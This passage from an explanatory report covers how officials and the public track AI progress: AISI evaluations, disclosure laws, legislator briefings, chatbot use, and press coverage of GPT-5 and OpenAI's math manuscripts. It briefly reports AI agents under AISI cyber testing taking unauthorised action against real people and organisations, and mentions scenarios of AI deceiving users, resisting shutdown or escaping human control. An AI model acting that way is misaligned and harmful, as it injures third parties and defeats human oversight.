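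AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that the limit also affects how fast models seem to improve. Newer models gain more from a bigger compute budget, so progress looks much faster when testers allow one. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* adds that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30 percent of tasks. So when a minister hears that AI's cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, that figure applies to one set of tasks and one budget.

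AISI has had trouble building harder tests quickly enough. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI said Zero Energy was "solved the first time we used it". AISI can't measure a trend with a test that lasts only one round. The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that Astra could break into a well-guarded company.

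AISI also compares open and closed models, which doesn't require a test that stays hard for years. In July 2026, it found that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Officials can use this gap to estimate how long they have before an ability that a few companies control becomes available to everyone.

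### What AISI can't see

Companies give AISI their models voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic didn't provide Claude Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

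Missing a model matters more for measuring the pace than for most of AISI's other work. If AISI doesn't get the strongest model in a given period, its chart will show a slowdown that didn't happen, then a jump when it tests the next one.

Testing a finished model also reveals little about how quickly its maker is building the next one, so AISI has to rely on the companies' own figures for that. On November 30 it published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about AI's growing role in AI research. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that AISI drew on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six days' worth of work each working day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

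AISI acknowledged that many of these figures were the companies' internal estimates. It also warned that governments may learn about new abilities very late because companies use models internally before releasing them. Burnham was therefore getting much the same evidence about the pace inside companies as a careful reader of their announcements, though with expert advice on how to interpret it.

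### The American counterpart

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for the American government. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it worked with the UK's AISI on pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that year and, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

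Some of CAISI's public work compares Chinese models with American ones. In July 2026, for example, CAISI and AISI found that China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models on cyber tasks. That helps officials judge the size of the American lead, but not the overall pace, because both countries could be speeding up or slowing down together.

The government can see far more about advanced AI models than it publishes. On June 2, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts proposed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials finished the framework for these reviews by August 1, but that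 the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish it. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent a coalition letter asking Trump to release the framework.

If companies follow the order, American officials will know about new models a month before the public. A month is useful for fixing security holes, but it may cover only part of the time between a model's first internal use and its release.

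### The *International AI Safety Report*

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. They published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first full edition to the chair of the Commons science committee with a letter (Kyle, 2025), so the assessment reaches legislators directly.

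The second edition took about a year. Planning ran from February to July 2025. Outside specialists then reviewed early drafts, and a combined draft went to senior researchers, companies, campaign groups and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. Bengio and colleagues list China among the countries, but not the United States, where the companies with the strongest models are based.

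All this reviewing makes the report hard to dismiss as one group's opinion, but also slow to publish. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Two months after publication, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose 80% time horizon METR put at about four hours. If "reliably" means 80% of the time, the report's figure was by then too low by a factor of eight. If horizons double every 4.3 months, a figure from December 2025 will be nearly ten times too low by February 2027, a year after the second edition.

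The organisers have tried to fill the gap with shorter updates. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management a month later. A yearly report can correct someone who last thought about AI in 2023, but an official who needs to know whether progress has sped up since the spring needs another source.

### Would the reporting laws reveal a change of pace?

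The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. The department proposed quarterly reports but never completed the rule, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The main rules now are:

| Rule | Who reports | What, and to whom | When |
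|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations | To the public: a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model. To the state's Office of Emergency Services: safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days; summaries normally every three months |
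| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | To the public: a safety framework. To the state: safety incidents | Incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Makers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, usually because training took more than 10^25 operations | To the European Commission: notice of the model, and serious incidents | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; incidents without undue delay |
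| White House Accord, signed in September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, voluntarily | To a committee of the company's own board: findings of an internal team and an outside auditor | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; first board meeting planned by January 31, 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws and also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

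If a company's models started to improve twice as fast and nothing went wrong, the incident rules would produce no reports. The report California requires on each new model would show some of the change, but only when the company released a model, and companies already publish most of what the report contains in system cards.

The quarterly summaries that companies send to California come closer to showing officials the pace of progress, since they cover internal models and arrive on a schedule. A company that considered faster research a catastrophic risk would have to mention it. But the law requires summaries of risk assessments rather than test scores, so a company could describe the risk as low every quarter even if its models began improving twice as fast. California also doesn't publish the summaries.

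California's definition could also miss important models, such as the Claude models that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the initial training, but a model whose total stays below 10^26 isn't a frontier model under the law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should catch more of these models. But officials can't tell from a notice that a model has passed a threshold how much of its capability comes from better algorithms.

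OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for frontier AI models. Under the code, they define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. If a company moved that date from 2029 to 2027, the Commission's AI Office would have good evidence that the company expected faster progress. The estimates are coarse, though, because a tier may span several generations of models, and the companies set the boundaries between tiers themselves.

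The White House Accord covers the right information but keeps it inside the companies. It asks them to monitor their models' capabilities during training, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and outsiders have no other regular source for this information. But it sets no common testing method, so even if the auditors' reports became public, nobody could easily compare two companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines, but none for the auditors to finish their work.

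No law required METR's review of Anthropic, which produced the clearest evidence so far of a company doubling its pace. Embedded evaluators may produce more such reviews, but only at companies that give them access.

### What do officials know?

Nobody appears to have published a survey that asks members of a national legislature a factual question about AI's pace, such as how long a task the best models can complete. Without such a survey, no one can say how many legislators would answer correctly or whether they know more than their voters.

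The closest evidence is a survey of American local policymakers that Hatz, Dreksler, Wei and Zhang ran in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many said they felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. How informed they felt may differ from how much they knew, and they answered before almost every model discussed today was released. Policy professionals have also made forecasts for LEAP, the expert forecasting panel, but they are specialists and may know far more than a typical legislator.

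Campaigners who brief legislators offer more recent impressions. ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligent AI, gave introductory briefings to 140 UK parliamentarians or their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive its users or resist being shut down. A campaigner in Washington, whom she also quotes, met a member of Congress in February 2025 who didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works. Two months later, a district office director asked the campaigner for material explaining what a data centre is.

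These accounts are believable, but they are weak evidence about officials in general. About 42% of ControlAI's briefings involved members of the House of Commons, or roughly 59 offices out of 650. Legislators who agreed to a meeting may have been unusually interested in AI or aware that they knew little about it. The briefers didn't ask everyone the same questions, and people remember surprising ignorance better than an ordinary, well-informed conversation. ControlAI also benefits if lawmakers seem uninformed but persuadable, because García Martínez uses these stories to argue that campaigns like hers deserve more money and staff.

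None of the stories is about the pace of improvement. Someone can know exactly how engineers train a model without knowing how quickly models are improving.

ControlAI's list of supporters has the same limitation. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. The statement mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation but doesn't mention the pace of progress. A signature therefore shows that a politician is willing to be associated with the cause, but not necessarily that they understand how fast AI is improving.

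Officials' public statements are another source. Giving evidence to MPs on November 30, Burnham quoted AISI's conclusion that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, and its warning that this was "highly uncertain". IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his comments to AISI's research, in which the latest exact doubling time was still the one from February. Burnham also said that frontier models were advancing much faster than anyone expected, but some forecasts, including *AI 2027*, had predicted even faster progress. He seems to have understood the direction of the evidence well, but statements like these mostly reflect how well a leader was briefed. We can't use them to judge the understanding of the hundreds of legislators who don't have AISI to advise them.

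### Who else informs them

Legislators have little time to follow AI closely. García Martínez notes that UK parliamentarians often have teams of only two to five people, who must cover every subject that comes before Parliament. Parliamentary libraries help by summarising the research. A House of Lords Library briefing, for example, explains how future systems might escape human control and notes that experts disagree about how likely this is. Such briefings are more useful for learning the arguments than for keeping up with the latest models.

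AI company leaders have direct access to top politicians. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before he appeared before MPs and planned to speak to Altman soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Sunak had heard from the same three men in 2023. These executives know more about frontier AI than almost anyone else, but they also have a commercial interest in it.

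Lobbyists reach many more offices. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists who worked for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet or Amazon in 2024, including 18 for OpenAI. Most of these companies also lobby on matters such as tax and competition, so the total is a poor measure of how many people discuss AI's pace with Congress. It still gives a sense of how outnumbered the other side is, since ControlAI usually sent two people to each of its meetings in Britain.

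Committees can question experts in public, but only if the experts attend. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Its chair complained in Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that AISI didn't reply until September and then proposed a date when Parliament wasn't sitting. The prime minister had AISI's advice that autumn while the committee couldn't get a meeting, so what "the government knows" can be limited to a few dozen people.

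Another Commons letter that September asked ministers what developers had to report after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It also raised concerns that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role. People with both technical knowledge and government experience are scarce, and companies can hire them too.

### Reports, demonstrations and Washington's change of mind

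In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. That June, the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its testing body, now called CAISI. In its AI Action Plan in July, the administration still told CAISI to test frontier models for threats to national security, but it treated AI mainly as a race with China in which regulation might slow the United States down.

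In April 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen since it began testing. In May CAISI signed its three new agreements, and the White House was considering an AI working group. The order on early access followed in June and the Accord in September. The administration had earlier warned against fretting about safety, but it was now asking companies to show it their models before anyone else.

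The timing suggests that demonstrations prompt governments to act more than reports do. By February, AISI's Trends Report and the second *International AI Safety Report* had both described rapid improvement in cyber skills, but neither led to a comparable response in Washington. In Britain, AISI had also calculated its faster doubling time by February, but ministers wrote their open letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), *AI cyber threats*, on April 15, after Mythos Preview appeared. They warned that new models could do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software.

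Officials can act on a demonstration more easily than on a trend. When a model can break into company networks, the people who protect those networks have urgent work to do, and governments already had agencies, budgets and emergency plans for cyberattacks. A minister who learns that the doubling time has shortened has no obvious next step, and governments have no department for handling AI that improves faster than expected.

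The case for reports is that officials needed someone they trusted to tell them whether the demonstration was real. AISI had spent over two years building cyber tests, so it could check Mythos Preview within weeks and compare it with earlier models. Without that history of testing, officials might have dismissed Anthropic's announcement as marketing, since companies often make dramatic claims about their own products.

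One episode can't settle the question, and officials faced other pressures, including an approaching election and public worry about AI. The cut from 90 days' access to 30 shows that alarm over the new models didn't override every other concern. Washington Technology describes the June order as focused on cybersecurity, so officials may have taken Mythos Preview very seriously as a hacking tool without forming any view on how soon a much stronger model would follow.

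Governments that wait for demonstrations will also act late. By the time officials see a model demonstrate a dangerous ability, its developer has had the model for weeks or months, and downloadable models may match it within the year. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that she loses sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with the institutions that must respond.

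### More disclosure or more expertise?

People who want stronger disclosure laws argue that a government can't test a model it doesn't know exists. A rule could require companies to report every three months the scores of their best internal models and the date each one finished training. AISI's difficulties in September show how quickly voluntary access can disappear. Burnham has proposed an international principle that developers should be open with governments and the public about what they know. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

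The main objection is that companies would be evaluating their own models. They would choose how hard to test each one and how to describe the results, and an office with few technical staff might not notice what they left out. Thresholds written into law also go out of date, as Kaplan's figures show. If detailed reports leaked, they could help rivals or foreign spies, so companies would press for secrecy, and the public might learn nothing.

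Others would rather give governments the people and equipment to assess the pace themselves. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government was trying to catch up (CNAS, 2025). A bill in the US Senate, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, would establish federal standards, metrics and evaluation tools for AI.

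Skilled testers can find abilities that a routine test would miss. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave a single model, and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Their best set-up also matched the performance of an ordinary one while using about 13% as much text. An official who read only the company's first score would have had no reason to suspect that the model could do better.

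A government that tests AI models itself has to protect the public from its own experiments as well as from the companies' products. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an account of the incident and has since tightened its security.

Disclosure is the more urgent need for measuring the pace, because the evidence of faster research is in company records, and outside tests can't reveal it. But someone has to check those records, and most of the offices that receive reports today weren't set up to do so. California's reports, for example, go to the office that coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. A useful rule would let government testers choose the tests, require companies to run them on internal models at fixed intervals, and let the testers repeat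 a sample of them.

No government has such a rule. In its November letter, AISI promised drafts of voluntary standards within weeks, including some on how open companies should be about automating their research.

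## How does news of AI progress reach the general public?

Unlike Britain's prime minister, who can ask AISI what a new model can do, members of the public judge AI's pace from chatbots, news reports, social media posts and occasional warnings from chief executives. These channels differ in their reach, their speed and the kinds of error they introduce.

### Where people hear about AI and whom they believe

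In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 US adults where they got information about AI. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), lists social media, traditional news media and science communicators as the top sources. When asked whom they would trust for guidance on AI safety, respondents favoured university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody, as did 35% of those who had never used AI.

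People therefore hear about AI mostly from sources other than the ones they trust most. The sources they trust also can't easily tell them how fast AI is improving, because university researchers rarely see unreleased models and the second *International AI Safety Report* took about a year to produce.

The Future of Life Institute, which published the survey, wants much stricter control of advanced AI, and its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), treats the results as a mandate for strong oversight. A sponsor's views are more likely to affect questions about regulation than a question about where people get information. But the trust question was about safety, and people might choose differently if asked who knows how fast AI is improving.

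Bryson Gillette also gave respondents a quiz on what AI can already do. High scorers relied most on science communicators and traditional news, while everyone else relied most on social media and traditional news. High scorers were also older, richer and more often college-educated, so the survey can't show that their choice of sources made them better informed.

More recent surveys mostly ask about news in general. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* reports a December 2025 Pew Research Center poll that asked Americans where they turn first for breaking news. The most common answer was their preferred news organisation, at 36%, down from 54% in 2018. Search engines followed at 28% and social media at 19%, while only 1% turned first to a chatbot. In May 2026, Gallup found that 57% of US adults didn't rely on AI tools for news at all. Although few people ask a chatbot for the latest news about AI, many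 judge AI by how well the chatbot answers their other questions.

### What people learn from using a chatbot

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 people, which found that about half of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Roughly three quarters of people aged 65 and over never use one. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, so these may be the only AI writing that many people knowingly see. A search company has to produce these summaries quickly and cheaply for an enormous number of searches, so it is unlikely to use its strongest model for them.

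People who use a chatbot see first-hand what AI can do, without relying on journalists, but they see only the model they have, which may be far behind the best one. The research centre Imagining the Digital Future (2025) found that 80% of 500 American chatbot users were on free versions in early 2025. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans puts the share of ChatGPT users who pay at only 5%.

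OpenAI has published some figures on how many people use its stronger models. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman disclosed how many users had been choosing a reasoning model on a given day. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the figures on his blog:

| Plan | Before GPT-5 | Just after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus ($20 a month) | 7% | 24% |

If about 5% of users paid at the time, roughly 1% of all users used a reasoning model on a typical day before the launch, and about 8% did afterwards. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, eleven months earlier, so most users, including some who had paid for access, had gone almost a year without trying the biggest advance of that period.

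Subscribers on the same plan also differ in how much they get from it. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that a Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as the median subscriber. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI treats more reasoning as more productivity and would profit from heavier use. The objection is fair, but the figure is still good evidence that people with the same subscription can see very different amounts of what a model can do.

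None of these figures shows how many people use the strongest models now. OpenAI's models passed a billion active users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*, but that total includes both people who occasionally ask for a recipe and people who run coding agents all day.

### Karpathy's two groups

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and former director of AI at Tesla, argued on X that two groups were talking past each other. One group had tried free ChatGPT in the previous year and based their view of AI on that experience. They laughed at its mistakes and shared videos of its voice mode failing simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The other group paid for the best coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research.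 They had watched agents finish work that would normally take days or weeks, and were much more worried about what might come next, especially in cybersecurity.

Karpathy thought that paying for a better model would close only part of the gap, because recent progress had been concentrated in technical work. Developers can train a model to program by running its code and rewarding it when the tests pass, but they have no comparable test for good writing or advice. Companies also earn more from business customers who want code, so they assign more people to improving their models' coding. Someone who paid $200 a month and asked only for help with emails could reasonably conclude that little had changed.

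Willison (2026) added that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although many people would expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one. When asked when its knowledge ended, it answered April 2024, two years earlier. The length of task that the best models can complete grows nearly fiftyfold in two years on METR's recent trend. People who saw a viral video of the voice mode failing could not tell from the video that the model was old.

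Karpathy was describing posts he saw online, but usage data fit his account. The Information reported in 2025 that coding made up 4.2% of ChatGPT use, compared with 36.9% for Claude. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and about one in ten or fewer used Claude. Some ChatGPT users may code in Codex or other apps, so the true difference in coding share is probably smaller than The Information reported.

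Professional programmers, by contrast, can overestimate AI's pace. They see AI at its best and may assume that it's improving as fast in law or teaching as in programming. Karpathy joked that this group suffered the most "AI psychosis", though he thought they had good reason to be amazed.

### Do people need a better model or a better product?

OpenAI describes the distance between what its models can do and what people do with them as a gap to close. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's products, argued in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that AI could do far more than most people experience day to day. Evans thinks this framing lets OpenAI avoid admitting that it hasn't yet made a product most people need.

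As evidence, Evans points to how little most people use ChatGPT. In 2025, 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages, or under three a day on average. He argues that if someone can't think of anything to ask a chatbot this week, a stronger model may not help. They may be stuck in front of an empty text box, or a chatbot may be the wrong tool for what they want to do.

The Pew survey partly supports Evans. Among people who don't use chatbots, six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third named not knowing how. OpenAI's own data suggest instead that people discover uses with practice. PYMNTS reports that after six months, people send 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for twice as many kinds of work. But the average would also rise if people who found no use for ChatGPT had already left, even if nobody's habits changed.

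Altman's figures suggest that product design matters a great deal. Before GPT-5, users had to pick a reasoning model from a confusing menu. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically when a question needed it, and the share of free users who got reasoning each day rose at least sevenfold, though their curiosity about AI hadn't suddenly grown.

Evans and Karpathy can both be right, since Evans explains why people use AI lightly and Karpathy describes what light users fail to see. But if Evans is right, giving everyone the strongest model for free wouldn't make the public much better informed about how fast AI is improving, because most people would still have no task that shows the difference between it and weaker models.

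### Studies of news coverage

News organisations reach people who have never used a chatbot, usually within hours of a big announcement. They also judge which announcements matter and what to conclude from them.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of these lessons. It covers 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 came up in the same search but were about something else, such as Air India. Two language models summarised the moral of each article and rated its tone, and human readers checked a sample of the morals.

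North American articles about AI carried lessons about risk, greed, exploitation and bias more often than articles elsewhere, and carried lessons about progress and cooperation less often. About 33% of them were negative, compared with 13–15% in other regions, but 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative too. AI articles were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson in North America than elsewhere, and the gap shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman controlled for tone. The gloomier coverage of AI that American and Canadian readers get is therefore largely due to the more negative tone of their news in general.

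Earlier studies reviewed by Piper and Pearman found that, before chatbots became popular, newspapers wrote much more about AI's effects on productivity than about ethics or regulation. Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage had since become more negative.

All these studies measure themes and tone, so they give little information about how the press covers the speed of AI progress. An article can be cautionary because AI is advancing alarmingly fast or because a company has oversold a product that barely works. The articles Piper and Pearman studied also stop in September 2024, the month OpenAI released its first reasoning model. To find out whether the press gives people an accurate idea of the pace, researchers would have to compare articles' descriptions of AI's abilities with test results from the same time.

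### Posts, podcasts and essays

Social media spreads news faster than the press and reaches younger people. The Media Insight Project (2026) found that 81% of Americans aged 13 to 17 get news and information from influencers. A post can reach millions of people before anyone has checked it, and people tend to share AI's most impressive successes and silliest failures.

In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts about the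 claim. It argues that the dispute obscured GPT-5's real usefulness in finding relevant papers in a scattered literature, a task that takes mathematicians a lot of time.

Newsletters and podcasts reach far fewer people but give them much more detail. Zvi Mowshowitz often writes thousands of words on a new model within days, including the footnotes that newspapers leave out. Only readers already interested in AI find such writing, so most of the public gets it second-hand, if at all. AI companies have also started to buy such outlets. The digest *Week of April 13, 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI acquired the technology talk show TBPN in April 2026 and said it wanted to support independent media.

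A few essays spread well beyond that audience. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and soon exceeds human control. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview the next month that he had read it. A story like this can make exponential growth vivid to someone who would never look at METR's chart. It also gives one possible future more definite dates and details than the evidence supports, and readers may remember the year in the title long after the authors have revised their estimates.

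In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted an essay on X called *Something Big Is Happening* that drew tens of millions of views there. Shumer warned readers not to judge AI by the free version of ChatGPT, as Karpathy did two months later. He also cited METR's finding that the best model could complete tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, but left out that it succeeded at tasks of that length only half the time. This made the model sound far more reliable than it was.

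### Warnings from company leaders

The heads of AI companies have seen their companies' internal models, and their statements make headlines around the world the same day. But they rarely publish the evidence behind a warning when they give it, and the public has little faith in their motives. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 2,064 US adults, in which large majorities thought companies were encouraging AI use to give themselves more power and to replace workers. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that only 5% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll believed the organisations developing AI represented their interests.

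People who distrust the speaker may dismiss an accurate warning as advertising. AI leaders make their warnings easier to dismiss by promising cures for diseases and radical abundance while also warning of mass job losses and existential risk. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* partly blames this mixture for the public's hostility.

Warnings also lose their meaning as people repeat them. Blaze Media's *AI's PR is in the toilet*, an opinion column, lists a 20% chance of annihilation from Elon Musk, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Dario Amodei, and a 10–20% chance of human extinction from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. "Really badly" could cover many outcomes short of extinction, and only Hinton's figure comes with a period, the coming decades, but listing the three together makes them look like estimates of the same danger. None of them measures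 how fast AI is improving, since someone who expects a catastrophe in two years and someone who expects one in forty could give the same percentage.

### The stall story of 2025

After weeks of hype, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on August 7, 2025. Fast Company (2025) described the reaction on social media as muted, with confusion and anger that OpenAI had removed older models people had grown attached to. Within a week, The New Yorker published the computer scientist Cal Newport's article "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and other commentators asked whether AI had hit a wall.

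METR's measurements showed no such wall. Between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 eight months later, the time horizon doubled about every four months, slightly faster than the trend since 2023.

People could still feel let down by GPT-5, for different reasons. Enthusiasts had already used OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, so GPT-5 was one more modest step for them. Most free users had never tried a reasoning model and stood to gain much more, but on a typical day just after the launch, 93% of them still didn't use one. The name also led many people to expect a jump as large as the one to GPT-4, OpenAI's previous big advance. GPT-5 was a very large jump from the original GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released most of that improvement gradually, in models with other names.

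The sceptics were right that companies could no longer count on large gains from simply training bigger models on more text, as Newport argued. OpenAI's loss record later supported this. But models were still improving through reasoning training, and much of the commentary treated a slowdown in one method as a slowdown in AI overall.

The story lasted until coding agents improved that winter. In October 2025, Karpathy had said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that agents didn't work well yet and that fixing their problems would take about a decade. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. By late December, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He later said that he wrote most of his code by hand in November but left about 80% of his coding to agents in December.

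On METR's chart, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 was slightly smaller than expected from the trend, though well within the margin of error. Programmers' lives changed much more abruptly than the measurements did. A plausible reason is that an agent saves time only if checking and repairing its work takes less time than doing the job by hand, so a modest gain in reliability can make a tool that had been a nuisance worth using every day.

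News of the change took months to spread. Programmers noticed in December, Shumer's essay reached a mass audience in February, and in April Karpathy still saw many people judging AI by the previous year's models. Anyone relying on headlines would have heard that AI had stalled in August and leapt forward by February, although METR's measurements had risen fairly steadily throughout.

### What OpenAI posted in October 2026

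By the autumn of 2026, reporters had reasons to be wary of OpenAI's mathematical announcements. They remembered the Erdős posts, and in September OpenAI had described its Navier–Stokes result on a press call before publishing the proof, as The Next Web reported. Two mathematicians working on related problems accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which it denied. The dispute dominated the coverage, including Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). More than 8,000 people signed a statement by mathematicians that criticised OpenAI for rushing.

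OpenAI handled the next release differently, consulting an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, and publishing the manuscripts together with the announcement on October 6. There were 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI also posted shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten families and estimates of the computing power used. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

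Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI mathematics manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the unchecked ones could contain errors.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised another 14 to repair proofs, correct claims, clarify assumptions and update a citation. In total, it withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts, or 2.4%.

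### How mathematicians checked the manuscripts

If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians don't have to check its steps, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and decide whether the answer matters. Somebody has to read the arguments in the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, a much lower share than in the release as a whole. The article also reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

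Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Opinions on the writing differed. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he read cited other people's work better.

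Much of the criticism was about how OpenAI published the results. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought it should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, said the day had opened a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

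### How the press told it

Journalists had the same 722 manuscripts to write about, but readers could come away with very different impressions:

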